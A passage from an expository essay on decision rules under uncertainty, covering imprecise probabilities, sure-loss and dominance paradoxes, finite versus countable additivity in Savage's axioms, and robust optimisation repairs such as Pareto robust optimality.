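A narrower range for q would also make her pay to cancel. The bet has a negative expected utility if the probability of heads is below 4/9, so with a range from 0.4 to 0.6 she would pay up to 0.08. Grünwald and Halpern (2014), in *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*, illustrate this spreading of probabilities, which statisticians call dilation, with a case from Peter Walley. Somebody tosses a fair coin twice, but the second toss may depend on the first in any way, so the two might always agree or always differ. Seeing the first toss widens the probability of heads on the second from one half to the whole range from 0 to 1.

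The example doesn't contradict a theorem by Schervish and colleagues, who prove that if worst-case expected utility requires taking each of several bets rather than not betting, the bets can't add up to a sure loss. If the total were negative in every state, its expected utility would be negative under any distribution in the set. At least one of the bets would then have negative expected utility under that distribution, so the rule wouldn't require it. The theorem doesn't cover the cancellation, because before the announcement cancelling is worse than keeping the bet by 0.6 under every distribution. She pays to cancel afterwards only because her set of distributions has changed and she already holds the bet.

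### Looking ahead and keeping to a plan

An agent who looks ahead avoids the sure loss. She predicts that she will cancel after either answer, so she treats accepting as worth −0.5 and declines. But she also gives up a bet with an expected utility of 0.1 under every distribution she considers.

Looking ahead can also make her pay to avoid free information. Suppose she can pay 0.05 to take the bet without hearing the announcement. This has an expected utility of 0.05, which is better than declining, so she pays and ends with 0.95 on heads or −0.85 on tails. If she had taken the free bet and ignored the announcement, she would have had 1 or −0.8, which is 0.05 more in every state. So in this problem looking ahead leads her to a strictly dominated plan. She could argue that she couldn't have carried out the better plan, because she knew she would cancel.

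An agent who keeps to a plan doesn't have this difficulty. She compares complete plans at the start and finds that accepting the bet and never cancelling has the highest worst-case expected utility, 0.1. She accepts, hears the answer and keeps the bet. But to do so she has to go against her own rule at the second step, where cancelling is better by that rule, at −0.5 compared with −0.782 for keeping the bet.

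Grünwald and Halpern explain such conflicts by treating the problem as a game against a bookie who chooses a distribution from the set. If the bookie must choose before the announcement, the agent should follow the plan that was best at the start, which in this example ignores the announcement. If he can choose afterwards, she should update on what she hears. He could then make q very low after a match and very high after a mismatch, so tails would be likely in both cases. Someone facing an event with a fixed but unknown probability is presumably in the first situation, since the probability can't change in response to the announcement. That seems to me a good reason to keep to the plan.

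Grünwald and Halpern prove that the two policies agree if the set of distributions is rectangular, a condition they take from Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider. Roughly, a rectangular set contains every combination of the probabilities that the agent might have after each answer. With such a set, an act is best before the announcement if and only if it is best afterward, provided that the problem is finite and every answer is possible under every distribution.

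The agent's set of distributions isn't rectangular. Her probability for heads is q after a match and 1 − q after a mismatch, so it can't be 0.01 in both cases. We could add distributions in which it is, but under those the coin lands heads only 1% of the time. The bet's lowest expected utility would then be −0.782 from the start, and she would decline it. Making the set rectangular therefore restores consistency here only if she stops relying on her knowledge that the coin is fair.

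### E-admissibility and maximality

Worst-case expected utility represents each act by a single number, while two other rules compare acts distribution by distribution. Maximality excludes an act if another act on the menu has a higher expected utility under every distribution in the set. Isaac Levi's E-admissibility permits an act only if it has the highest expected utility on the menu under at least one distribution. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes, 2007) compares six criteria, including these two.

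Schervish and colleagues apply the rules to their three acts when the probability of state 1 is between 0.25 and 0.75.

| Rule | An act is out if … | Permitted acts |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case expected utility | another act has a higher lowest expected utility | Third |
| Maximality | one other act is better under every distribution | First, second and third |
| E-admissibility | some act is better under each distribution, though not always the same one | First and second |

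The first two acts each have a lowest expected utility of 0.25, and the third has 0.4, so maximizing worst-case expected utility requires the third. Maximality also permits the third act, because neither of the others has a higher expected utility at every probability in the range. E-admissibility excludes it because, at each probability, at least one of the others has a higher expected utility.

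If the set contains every distribution and the menu is finite, maximality excludes exactly the acts that another act on the menu strictly dominates. Under the same conditions, E-admissibility also excludes acts that are strictly dominated only by a mixture, whether or not that mixture is available, and it excludes no others. The result for E-admissibility follows from a theorem by Schervish and colleagues about closed, convex sets of distributions, which include every weighted average of their members. If an act isn't best under any distribution in such a set, then some mixture of the acts that are best under at least one of them beats it under every distribution in the set.

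Maximality therefore permits the third act unless the coin flip is on the menu, while E-admissibility excludes it either way. Walley proved that the two rules agree if every mixture is on the menu and the set of distributions is closed. If the set isn't closed, they can differ even when every mixture is available. Schervish and colleagues construct a case in which an act is best under no distribution, yet no single mixture beats it under all of them.

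Neither rule excludes every weakly dominated act. The acts (1, 2) and (1, 3) have the same expected utility under a distribution that makes state 1 certain, so both rules permit both acts if the set contains that distribution. If every distribution in the set gives state 2 a positive probability, both rules exclude (1, 2). Walley's own version of maximality also requires that a permitted act not be weakly dominated.

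E-admissibility, like minimax regret, depends on the menu. It excludes the third act only when both of the other acts are available. If either is missing, the third act is best under some distributions, so the rule permits it. Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, argues that robust choice can legitimately violate the usual consistency conditions in this way.

A more practical complaint is that these rules may exclude very little. Nakharutai and colleagues observe that maximality can permit every act on the menu, and they design regret-based rules that permit no more than a fixed number. The relation between permitted acts also differs from a tie under maximin. Jansen and Rodemann (2026) explain in *Decision Making under Weakly Structured Information* that the chooser may be indifferent between the permitted acts or unable to compare them. If the chooser were indifferent,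 raising one act's payoffs slightly would settle the choice. But if the first of the three acts gained 0.01 in each state, maximality would still permit all three.

### Γ-maximin against E-admissibility

*A contrast between two decision rules for use with (convex) sets* (Seidenfeld 2004) compares Γ-maximin with E-admissibility, and Grünwald and Halpern cite it on time inconsistency, the conflict between plans made before and after learning something. Seidenfeld's joint paper with Schervish, Joseph Kadane and Levi sets out the main differences. Γ-maximin ranks all acts on one scale, and the order of two acts doesn't depend on what else is available. E-admissibility provides no such ranking, but it satisfies a form of the Independence axiom of expected utility theory, which Γ-maximin violates. If E-admissibility excludes two acts, it also excludes any mixture of them. But Γ-maximin excludes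 the first and second acts in the table and requires the coin flip between them when it is available.

Schervish and colleagues add that rules like Γ-maximin, which rank acts but violate Independence, are incoherent in some sequences of choices. For example, the agent prefers the coin flip to the third act before the toss, but after it she prefers the third act to whichever act the coin selects.

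The rules also differ in the sure-loss example. After either answer, keeping the bet is best if the probability of heads is above 1/6, and cancelling is best if it is below. E-admissibility therefore permits either choice, but Γ-maximin requires the agent to cancel.

But E-admissibility can permit a sure loss that Γ-maximin avoids. Suppose somebody offers the agent a ticket that pays 1 if the event occurs, at a price of 0.9, and then a ticket that pays 1 if the event doesn't occur, also at 0.9. The lowest expected utility of each ticket is −0.89, so under Γ-maximin she declines both. Under E-admissibility she may buy the first, because buying it is best if the event's probability is above 0.9. She may then buy the second, because adding it is best if the probability is below 0.1. She has then paid 1.80 for two tickets that together pay exactly 1. Maximality permits the same purchases. The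 theorem about sure losses doesn't rule this out, because it covers only bets that a rule requires.

### Choosing among permissible plans

One remedy is to apply the rule to whole plans. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum coauthored by Jesse Clifton argues that this lets an agent with imprecise probabilities avoid dominated strategies without settling on a single distribution. It uses a rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality, from another forum post, *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. Roughly, of the plans still open to her, the agent discards any that are worse than another now or were at an earlier stage, and may pick any that remain.

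In the ticket example, buying neither ticket is better than buying both by 0.8 in every state. At the start, the rule therefore discards the plan of buying both, and the plan remains discarded after she has bought the first ticket.

Accepting the bet on the coin and never cancelling has an expected utility of 0.1 under every distribution, so it beats declining (0) and accepting but always cancelling (−0.5). It does not rule out the other two plans. Cancelling only after a match has an expected utility of 0.25 − 0.9q, which is above 0.1 if q is below 1/6. Cancelling only after a mismatch is better than never cancelling if q is above 5/6. The agent may follow any of the three remaining plans, none of which loses in every state.

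Clifton and his coauthor suggest that she could use a further principle, such as worst-case expected utility or minimax regret, to choose between permissible plans. Under worst-case expected utility, she would choose never to cancel here, as would an expected utility maximiser who gave the event a probability of one half. This illustrates their more general point that arguments from sure loss show that an agent should behave as if she had some prior distribution, but don't show which one, or that she must believe in it or calculate with it.

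I find this persuasive as long as she keeps to the plan. One permissible plan is to cancel after a match and another is to cancel after a mismatch, so if she chooses again after the announcement, she can cancel either way. Someone disposed to cancel in both cases is back to losing 0.5 in every state. A single run wouldn't reveal the mistake, because she hears only one of the two announcements.

The theorems in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* don't settle this case. They cover agents who reconsider at each step, who reason backwards from the end, or who keep to their first plan. But they assume that agents can't compare some outcomes and have precise beliefs, so learning something can't turn an agent's single probability for an event into a range.

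In the discussion of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, one reader objected that once an agent has picked a plan, it behaves as if its preferences were complete. The reply was that the choice doesn't commit the agent on other occasions. Offered A, a slightly better version of A, and an incomparable B, it might pick B today and the better A tomorrow. This freedom matters more for the post's purpose of helping to design an AI agent that would willingly shut down than for avoiding dominance, which requires only that the agent's choices together form a good plan.

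One can also deny that the agent must avoid the loss. Clifton and his coauthor mention Brian Hedden's time-slice rationality, which treats the agent before the announcement and the agent after it as different decision-makers. On this view, the later agent has no duty to spare the earlier one a sure loss, although the earlier one should bind the later one if she can. If she can't, even then she should decline the bet, because she can foresee the cancellation.

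## Whether expected utility does better

On finite tables, maximin's trouble with dominance lends some support to expected utility. If every state has a positive probability, an improvement in any state raises an act's expected utility, so the rule excludes every weakly dominated act. Maximin can miss such an improvement because it considers only the worst case. With a probability of one half for each state, (1, 2) has an expected utility of 1.5 and (1, 3) has 2, whereas maximin ranks them equally.

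This advantage disappears if state 2 has probability zero, because both acts then have an expected utility of 1. In finite tables, expected utility has no advantage on strict dominance, since maximin and minimax regret respect it too. With infinitely many states, the comparison depends on how the probabilities add up.

### Finite and countable additivity

A probability is finitely additive if, for any finite number of mutually exclusive events, the probability that one of them occurs is the sum of their probabilities. It is countably additive if the same holds for any infinite sequence of such events.

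A fair lottery with one ticket for every positive whole number shows the difference between countable and finite additivity. Each ticket must have zero probability of winning, because if they all had the same positive probability, the probabilities of enough tickets would add up to more than 1. Under countable additivity, the probability that some ticket wins would be an infinite sum of zeros, which is zero. But some ticket is certain to win, so countable additivity rules this lottery out, while finite additivity allows it.

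Stinchcombe (1997), in *Countably Additive Subjective Probabilities*, builds such a probability from fair lotteries with n tickets. The probability of a set is the limit of its share of the tickets as n grows, which is 1/2 for the even numbers, 1/7 for the multiples of seven and 0 for the powers of two. For sets whose share has no limit, a theorem guarantees that we can choose values consistently.

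Bruno de Finetti thought that a theory of probability should allow this lottery. As *Beyond Finite Additivity* explains, he objected that countable additivity looks like a purely formal axiom but forces people to give nearly all the probability to a finite number of tickets. If the tickets have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, for example, the first ten have 99.9% of the total.

### The tie between 0 and 1/n

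Maximin ranks act a, which pays 0 in every state, equally with act b, which pays 1/n in state n. Maximising expected utility also ties them if the chooser treats the states as a fair lottery. Only the first 999 states give b an advantage above 1/1000, and together they have probability zero, so the expected gain from choosing b is at most 1/1000. The same argument works for any other positive number, so the expected gain is zero.

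With weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the expected gain is

1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 1/2 + 1/8 × 1/3 + … = ln 2 ≈ 0.69,

and expected utility requires b.

In general, expected utility respects strict dominance if probabilities are countably additive. Suppose b strictly dominates a, and sort the states by the size of b's advantage: at least 1, then from 1/2 up to 1, then from 1/3 up to 1/2, and so on. Every state belongs to some group, so by countable additivity the probabilities of the groups add up to 1, and at least one group has a positive probability. The expected gain is at least that probability times the smallest advantage the group allows, so it is positive. In the fair lottery, each group contains a single state with probability zero, so the proof fails.

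The proof also needs finite expected utilities. In the St Petersburg game, a player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads and receives 2ⁿ if that happens on toss n. The expected payoff is infinite, and adding 1 to every payoff leaves it infinite. Expected utility therefore ranks the two games equally, even though the second uniformly dominates the first, just as maximin ranks −n and −n + 1 equally.

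Expected utility's tie in the fair lottery is easier to defend than maximin's. If b paid a million in state 1, both rules would still tie the two acts. But the expected utility maximiser gives state 1 probability zero, and for any fixed amount, however small, she gives probability zero to gaining more than that. Stinchcombe describes this as "not very much dominance". Someone who follows maximin has no such belief about how little she is giving up.

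### Savage's axioms

An expected utility maximiser could avoid these ties by adopting countably additive probabilities, but the best-known argument for maximising expected utility does not yield them. In 1954 Savage derived both utilities and probabilities from a person's preferences among acts, assuming that those preferences satisfy seven axioms. He counted every set of states as an event and every function from states to outcomes as an act. The first six axioms imply that the person ranks acts with finitely many outcomes by expected utility, and the seventh extends this to all acts.

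The axioms require infinitely many states and let the chooser divide any event into parts with any share of its probability. So no single state can have positive probability, because she could not divide it. If the states can be numbered, countable additivity therefore fails, as it does in the fair lottery. *Clarification of some mathematical misunderstandings about Savage's foundations of statistics, 1954* (Wakker 1993) explains that for larger state spaces, whether countable additivity can hold depends on set theory. The continuum hypothesis, a further assumption, rules it out there too. Without such an assumption, a countably additive probability might exist, but nobody could construct it.

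Wakker also gives an example in which the states are the fractions between 0 and 1, and the probability of an interval is its length. Payoffs run from 0 to 1, and an expected utility maximizer whose utility equals payoff satisfies all of Savage's axioms. If we number the fractions and an act pays 1/n on the n-th, she is indifferent between that act and one that always pays 0.

*Savage's Axioms Usually Imply Violation of Strict Stochastic Dominance* (Wakker 1993) addresses the same difficulty. One act stochastically dominates another if it has at least as good a chance of reaching every payoff level and a better chance of reaching some. Wakker shows that people who satisfy Savage's axioms usually violate this dominance if their utilities fill an interval. In one example, the agent is willing to exchange an act for another that is certain to yield less. However, an agent who satisfies the axioms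 never strictly prefers the dominated act, and she respects strict dominance between acts with finitely many outcomes.

### Losing the same amount in every state

Stinchcombe considers a second kind of paradox more serious because the agent gives up a fixed amount rather than one that shrinks towards zero. This paradox can affect even an agent who respects dominance in every individual choice.

Suppose she gives state n a probability of 1/2ⁿ⁺¹ (1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on). These probabilities add up to only one half, and she spreads the other half evenly over all the states, as in the fair lottery. Every state has a positive probability, so she never permits even a weakly dominated act. In an example due to Adams, somebody offers her one bet for each state. Bet n pays her 1/2ⁿ⁺¹ for certain but costs her, say, 0.9 if state n occurs. Its expected value is a tenth of the certain payment, so she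 wants every bet. If she takes them all, the certain payments add up to 0.5 and she loses 0.9 on one bet, so she ends with −0.4 whichever state occurs.

She would refuse the bets as a single package, which has an expected value of −0.4, and she would profit on average from any finite number of them. The loss therefore requires infinitely many transactions, whereas an example by Seidenfeld and Schervish requires only two.

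The agent gives an event E a probability of one half, and she will later learn a number. If E fails, the number is n with probability 1/2ⁿ. If E occurs, each number has half that probability, and she spreads the remaining half evenly over all the numbers. Every number is therefore twice as likely if E fails as if E occurs, so her probability for E drops to 1/3 whichever number she learns.

She holds an act that pays 60 if E doesn't occur and 0 if it does. This is worth 30 to her, so she pays 1 to exchange it for a guaranteed 35. After she hears the number, her original act is worth 40 to her, so she pays another 1 to get it back. She now has her original act less 2, whatever happens. The loss resembles the one that an announcement caused under worst-case expected utility, but this agent assigns each event a single probability. Countable additivity would prevent the loss, because her earlier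 probability for E would be an average of the later ones.

Stinchcombe's remedy is to add ideal states that carry the probability the original states leave out. This makes the probability countably additive and leaves expected utilities unchanged when utility is continuous. In the added states where the probability lies, 0 and 1/n both become 0, so b's advantage has probability zero. Similarly, adding a state called "infinity" to the arctangent example turned strict dominance into weak dominance. One drawback is that some sets of added states cannot be assigned a probability. And if the original list of states was complete, it is odd to put all the probability on states that cannot occur.

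### Li and Yang's theorem

In 2026, Shuo Li and Jingni Yang generalised the tie. Li presents their result in a forum post, *Savage's Axioms Make Dominated Acts Expected Utility Maxima*, as a reply to a common premise in discussions of advanced AI that coherent preferences protect an agent from dominated choices.

Their dominance condition requires the agent to prefer f to g if f pays at least as much in every state and more throughout some non-null event. An event is null if changing the payoffs there never affects her preferences, which under expected utility means it has probability zero. They call this condition "strict dominance", but f need not pay more in every state. The condition is more demanding than a ban on strictly dominated acts and less demanding than a ban on weakly dominated ones.

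If the states can be numbered and outcomes are real numbers from an interval, such as amounts of money, no preference can satisfy all seven of Savage's axioms and this condition. The proof follows the 1/n example. Every state has probability zero. Let g pay some amount c in every state, and let f pay slightly more in each, with the extra amount shrinking towards zero as the state number rises. For any k, the first k states make no difference to expected utility, and in the rest the gain in utility is no more than it is in state k + 1. That bound shrinks to zero as k rises, so the acts tie. The proof requires that utility not jump immediately above c, but an increasing utility function has few enough jumps that a suitable c always exists. Since f pays more than g in every state, strict dominance fails in the ordinary sense too.

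Larger state spaces need another step, because their states cannot all be put in a numbered list. Li and Yang need an event with positive probability that divides into a numbered list of pieces that each have probability zero. They guarantee one by assuming the axiom of constructibility, which is roughly the claim that every set can be built up in stages from explicit definitions. Without such an event, there would have to be an infinite set of a size that the axiom rules out. The usual axioms of set theory neither prove nor refute the axiom of constructibility.

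The countable case is less new than the post suggests. Stinchcombe had already noted that any probability the chooser can divide finely enough would work in his example, because it gives every finite set probability zero. Li and Yang mainly add the uncountable case and the treatment of utilities that jump.

A version of the result also appeared at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, as *Savage Without Monotonicity*. Forum posts aren't refereed, and a conference appearance alone doesn't establish that anyone refereed the full proof. *Three Impossibility Theorems for Behavioral AI Alignment*, a 2026 funding proposal on Manifund, predicted that referees might demand stronger conditions on which events have probabilities. Refereeing matters more for the uncountable proof, which depends on several advanced theorems, than for the countable one, which readers can check themselves in a few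 lines.

### Ways to block the theorem

The ICML version describes the result as conditional and lists five changes that would block it. The examples in the table are added for illustration.

| Change | Why the tie disappears |
|---|---|
| Require countable additivity | Pieces with probability zero can't add up to an event with positive probability |
| Add dominance as an axiom | The axiom excludes any preference that ties the two acts |
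| Restrict the acts | If an act can have only finitely many outcomes, its gains can't shrink towards zero |
| Restrict the outcomes | If payoffs are in whole pence up to some limit, there is a smallest possible gain |
| Restrict the state space | With finitely many states, an event with positive probability contains a state with positive probability |

Some of these changes are harder to make than others. Adding dominance alone to Savage's axioms produces a contradiction when there are countably many states, so something else must be given up too. The axioms already rule out a finite state space, even without dominance.

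A commenter on the post argued for countable additivity. The construction needs infinitely many events of probability zero whose union has positive probability, and the commenter had the impression that finite additivity had fallen out of favour because it causes too many problems. The commenter asked whether any counterexample survives if probabilities are countably additive and only some sets of states count as events. Li agreed that none does. Expected utility, countable additivity and dominance are compatible on a restricted set of events, and this combination is widely used. Li would still keep the unrestricted version, because a general artificial intelligence should be able to evaluate every act. As far as Li knows, it is an open problem whether some rule other than expected utility could respect dominance on all acts.

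The commenter seems to have the stronger case. Li treats the restriction as a retreat from Savage's ambition, but according to Wakker's clarifying note, Savage allowed every set of states as an event only to simplify the presentation, and his results survive a suitable restriction. Stinchcombe adds that the restriction never binds in any one state, since changing an allowed act's outcome in a single state yields another allowed act. However, restricting the events doesn't by itself make the probabilities countably additive. That takes a further axiom, which Villegas supplied in 1964 and Kenneth Arrow included in a version of Savage's theory a year later.

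### Symmetry against strict dominance

In *Strict Dominance and Symmetry*, Alexander Pruss questions whether strict dominance applies when there are infinitely many states. Pruss considers a fair lottery with a ticket for every integer. One wager pays arctan(n) if ticket n wins and another pays arctan(n + 1), so the second strictly dominates the first. But the second is just the first with the tickets renumbered, and the numbering shouldn't matter in a fair lottery. By symmetry, we should therefore be indifferent between the wagers, even though strict dominance requires us to prefer the second.

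Acts 1 and 2 in the example by Mosquera and colleagues are related in the same way. Their Anonymity axiom allows a preference between the two acts because it relabels the states for the whole menu at once. Pruss's symmetry principle is stronger because it relabels the states for only one of the two wagers.

One could escape by denying that a fair infinite lottery is possible, so Pruss also constructs a case with an ordinary fair spinner. We choose an angle that is an irrational number of degrees, so that repeated turns by that angle never return a point to its start. We then group all the points that such turns connect and select one point from each group. Every point on the circle is some whole number of these turns from its group's selected point, counting backward turns as negative. A wager pays the arctangent of that number. If we turn the dial by one more step before reading the result,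 the number rises by 1 wherever the spinner stops, so the turned wager pays more in every state, even though the two wagers differ only in the position of the zero mark.

Pruss proves that preferences can respect both principles exactly when each symmetry, repeated enough times, returns at least one state to its starting place. This always happens in a finite state space, so the principles can conflict only when there are infinitely many states.

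He sees three ways out: rejecting strict dominance, rejecting the symmetry principle, or confining decision theory to wagers that somebody could carry out. The third works well for the spinner. That wager depends on selecting a point from each of infinitely many groups without any rule, so no casino could determine what it owed. Pruss shows that the conflict doesn't arise for wagers with well-defined expected utilities under a countably additive probability that respects the symmetry. Neither the third way out nor this result helps with the infinite lottery, because anyone can write down its wagers and it has no such probability.

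Of the other two, symmetry seems easier to give up. It treats the lottery wagers as equivalent because each, taken alone, offers the same prospects. But someone choosing between them can also compare their payoffs ticket by ticket and see that the second pays more whichever ticket wins. Without symmetry, however, she can't value each wager separately by its prospects. Pruss points out that strict dominance is compatible with a weaker symmetry principle, which requires only that a ranking stay the same when both wagers are rotated together. One preference that satisfies both principles ranks a wager higher only if it pays at least as much in every state, but this leaves most pairs of wagers unranked.

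### The property the rules share

Maximin, minimax regret and expected utility each give an act a single score. If b's payoff is at least as high as a's in every state, b's score is at least as good as a's, so none of the three rules requires a dominated act when the dominating act is available. But a gain in every state can leave the infimum, the largest regret or the expected utility unchanged, so the two acts can tie. Lexical maximin by rank ties 1/n with 2/n for much the same reason. With bounded payoffs, the ties arise under these conditions.

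| Rule | A weakly dominated act ties with its dominator if … | This can happen under strict dominance |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin | their worst payoffs are equal | With infinitely many states |
| Minimax regret | their largest regrets are equal | With infinitely many states and a third act |
| Expected utility, countably additive | the dominator's advantage has probability zero | Never |
| Expected utility, only finitely additive | an advantage above any fixed amount has probability zero | With infinitely many states |

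Without countable additivity, the robust rules and expected utility can permit the same dominated acts. In *What Finite Additivity Can Add to Decision Theory*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues prove that every minimax procedure in statistics also minimises expected loss under some prior, if priors need only be finitely additive. The obvious estimator in Stein's problem is minimax, so it is optimal for some expected utility maximiser, although the James–Stein estimator strictly dominates it.

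So expected utility does better only with countably additive probabilities, and someone choosing under severe uncertainty has none that she trusts. She could adopt some anyway, but they would do more than break ties. Suppose she uses the weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and considers an act that pays 1 in the first ten states and loses 500 in all the others. Its expected utility is about 0.51, so she would choose it over a certain 0. Someone who turned to maximin out of caution is unlikely to accept that choice just to distinguish 0 from 1/n.

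## Robust planning and ways to repair the rules

Someone who follows maximin can avoid choosing 0 over 1/n without adopting a full set of probabilities. Maximin and minimax regret never require a dominated act while its dominator is available, so she only has to be more selective among the acts they permit. She can discard the dominated ones or break ties with a probability distribution used only for that purpose. Operations researchers and computer scientists have developed both repairs for planning problems with far too many acts to list.

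### Discarding dominated acts

A chooser can discard weakly dominated acts before or after applying a rule. For maximin and minimax regret, the order makes no difference on a finite menu.

The proof starts from the fact that, on a finite menu, every dominated act is dominated by some undominated act. If b dominates a and c dominates b, then c dominates a. A chain in which each act dominates the one before it therefore never returns to an earlier act. On a finite menu, extending the chain must eventually lead to an undominated act, which dominates the first act in the chain.

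For maximin, let v be the highest worst payoff of any act on the menu. Discarding dominated acts first would change the result only if it lowered v, which it can't do, because if a dominated act guarantees v, so does an undominated act that dominates it. Whether the chooser discards dominated acts before or after applying maximin, the acts left are exactly the undominated ones whose worst payoff is v.

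The proof for minimax regret requires an extra step because an act's regret depends on which other acts are on the menu. In each state, at least one undominated act is best, so discarding the dominated acts doesn't change the best payoffs or the regrets of the remaining acts. A dominating act never has more regret than the act it dominates, so the smallest maximum regret also stays the same. The rest of the proof is as before.

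For some of the less well-behaved rules, it matters whether the chooser discards dominated acts before or after applying the rule. The by-value version of lexical maximin requires choosing (0, 0, 2) over (0, 1, 2), so she has nothing left if she discards dominated acts afterwards, but takes (0, 1, 2) if she discards them first. Under maximin safety, discarding the obsolete camera first leaves the travel and sports cameras tied, while discarding it afterwards leaves only the travel camera.

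On an infinite menu, discarding dominated acts can remove every act, as it would with the full set of arctangent acts. This can happen even when the range of states is bounded and the payoffs are continuous. Bertsimas, ten Eikelder and colleagues (2020) give an example in *Pareto Adaptive Robust Optimality via a Fourier-Motzkin Elimination Lens*. The chooser picks any number x ≥ 0 and receives xz, where z is unknown but lies between 0 and 1. Every x has a worst payoff of 0 and is dominated by any larger number.

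The order can also matter on infinite menus, even with two states. In this constructed example, the menu has one act for each positive whole number n, plus one extra act.

| | State 1 | State 2 | Worst payoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act n | 1 | 2 − 1/n | 1 | 1 |
| Extra act | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Maximin and minimax regret both permit all the numbered acts and exclude the extra one. But each numbered act is dominated by the next, so only the extra act is undominated. If we discard dominated acts after applying either rule, no acts remain. If we discard them first, only the extra act remains, and it might yield 0 even though every discarded act guaranteed at least 1. A sensible person would instead choose a numbered act with a large n.

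Even on finite menus, the repaired maximin rule can violate Independence of Irrelevant Actions. Suppose the menu is (1, 2), (1, 3) and (5, 1). All three acts have a worst payoff of 1, and the rule permits only (1, 3) and (5, 1). If (1, 3) is removed, the rule permits (1, 2) as well as (5, 1). Any rule that excludes every weakly dominated act must violate at least one of the nine axioms for maximin.

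### Dominance first, then the hard choice

This inconsistency between menus would not trouble the economist Charles Manski. In *Partial Prescriptions For Decisions With Partial Knowledge*, Manski (2008) argues that advice should help the chooser do well in the problem she actually faces, and a menu without (1, 3) is a different problem. He points out that Savage admitted he could not say much about why people should want consistency between choices.

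Respect for weak dominance passes Manski's test because it refers only to the payoffs of acts on the actual menu. If nothing dominates an act, the chooser knows of no other that surely improves on it. Manski concludes that respecting weak dominance is the only prescription everyone should accept under uncertainty, and he regards any undominated act as a rational choice. He would use maximin, minimax regret or expected utility only to choose among undominated acts.

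What remains may be most of the menu. In one of his examples, a farmer has three fields. She can plant corn or soy in the first, soy or nothing in the second, and corn or nothing in the third. Corn earns 2 in state 1 and loses 1 in state 2, soy does the reverse, and an empty field earns 0. The totals for her eight plans are:

| First, second and third field | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Corn, soy, corn | 3 | 0 |
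| Corn, soy, empty | 1 | 1 |
| Corn, empty, corn | 4 | −2 |
| Corn, empty, empty | 2 | −1 |
| Soy, soy, corn | 0 | 3 |
| Soy, soy, empty | −2 | 4 |
| Soy, empty, corn | 1 | 1 |
| Soy, empty, empty | −1 | 2 |

Dominance rules out only the two plans that leave two fields empty. The other six range from a guaranteed profit of 1 to a gamble between 4 and −2. Maximin and minimax regret both permit only the two plans that earn 1 in each state, but Manski thinks the farmer could rationally choose any of the six.

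The same table shows why the farmer should discard plans and not single crops. Suppose she applies maximin to each field separately. In the first field, corn and soy tie, with a worst payoff of −1. In the other two, leaving the field empty is best because it can't lose money. She therefore ends up with one of the two dominated plans. Discarding dominated crops field by field would not help, because no crop is dominated within any field. The dominance appears only in the total payoffs, where gains on one crop can offset losses on the other.

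Manski declines to say which rule the farmer should use for the remaining plans. He thinks a decision analyst should describe the properties of several rules and let her choose. His later paper, *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, describes a typical case from climate policy. Moderate cuts in emissions cost less than aggressive ones but risk more damage from warming, so neither policy dominates the other. His case for putting dominance first is strong, mainly because so little depends on it. But a policy maker presumably wants a rule for decisions like this one, and a standard that counts every undominated act as rational doesn't help her make them.

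### Breaking ties with a probability

The second repair keeps the rule and compares the acts it permits by their expected payoffs, using a probability that gives every state positive weight. If each of two states has weight one half, for example, the chooser takes (1, 3) over (1, 2).

On a finite table, the decision-maker can never choose a weakly dominated act. If b weakly dominates a permitted act a, the rule also permits b, and b has the higher expected payoff. The same argument applies to minimax regret. She can compare expected regrets instead of expected payoffs, since the best payoffs on the menu cancel in any comparison.

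If there are infinitely many states but they can be numbered, and payoffs are bounded, a probability with countably additive weights such as 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on is enough. If the state can be any number between 0 and 1, no probability can give every state positive weight. But if payoffs vary continuously, it's enough to give every interval positive weight, because an act that is better at one point is also better at nearby points.

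Bringing probabilities back has a smaller drawback here than under expected utility. The chooser uses them only to decide between acts with the same worst payoff, so they can never lead her to accept a lower one. With the weights above, expected utility favoured an act that might lose 500 over a certain 0, but under the repaired maximin rule she still takes the 0.

But the probabilities also break ties between acts when neither dominates the other, such as (0, 4, 1) and (0, 1, 3). If the last two states are equally likely, the first act has the higher expected payoff. If the third state is twice as likely as the second, the second act does. She trusts neither of these probability judgements. This hardly matters where ties are rare, but where they are common, the untrusted probabilities may end up determining most of the decisions. Someone who objects to this can discard the dominated acts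 and leave the other ties unbroken.

### Pareto robust optimisation

In robust optimisation, a planner usually chooses from infinitely many plans, such as every way of dividing a budget between investments. A scenario is one possible combination of values for the unknown quantities, and the uncertainty set contains all the scenarios she wants to guard against. She looks for a plan whose result in its worst scenario is as good as possible.

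Often many plans are worst-case optimal, and a solver returns one of them without regard to how it performs in other scenarios. Iancu and Trichakis (2014), in *Pareto Efficiency in Robust Optimization*, pointed out this problem for linear models. They call a worst-case optimal plan Pareto robustly optimal if no other worst-case optimal plan weakly dominates it, with scenarios as the states. This amounts to applying maximin and then removing weakly dominated acts. Comparing the plan only with other worst-case optimal plans is enough, because any plan that dominates a worst-case optimal plan is itself worst-case optimal.

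For linear models, a shortcut that Bertsimas and colleagues also use avoids comparing a plan with infinitely many others in infinitely many scenarios. The planner first finds the best worst-case value. She then picks one scenario in the interior of the uncertainty set and finds the plan that does best in it among those that still achieve the worst-case value.

To see why one scenario is enough, suppose that another plan y dominates the chosen plan x. Then y does better than x in some scenario. A line from that scenario to the interior one can be extended slightly beyond it, because the interior scenario is not on the edge. At the far end of the line, y is at least as good as x. The advantage of y changes linearly along the line, so at the interior scenario it is a weighted average of a positive number and a nonnegative one. This makes y better than x at the interior scenario, which contradicts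 the choice of x.

Comparing two plans at a scenario on the edge of the uncertainty set can fail to show that one dominates the other. Suppose two unknown quantities, z₁ and z₂, each lie between 0 and 1. One plan yields z₁ and another yields z₁ + z₂, so both have a worst-case payoff of 0. Both yield 1 at the edge scenario (1, 0), but at (0.5, 0.5) the first yields 0.5 and the second yields 1.

This shortcut is another form of the tie-breaking repair. When payoffs are linear in the unknown quantities, a plan's expected payoff equals its payoff in the average scenario. If a probability distribution gives weight to every part of the uncertainty set, its average scenario lies in the interior, so the planner can use that scenario without specifying the distribution. The shortcut has the same drawback as the repair, since a different interior scenario may lead to a different undominated plan.

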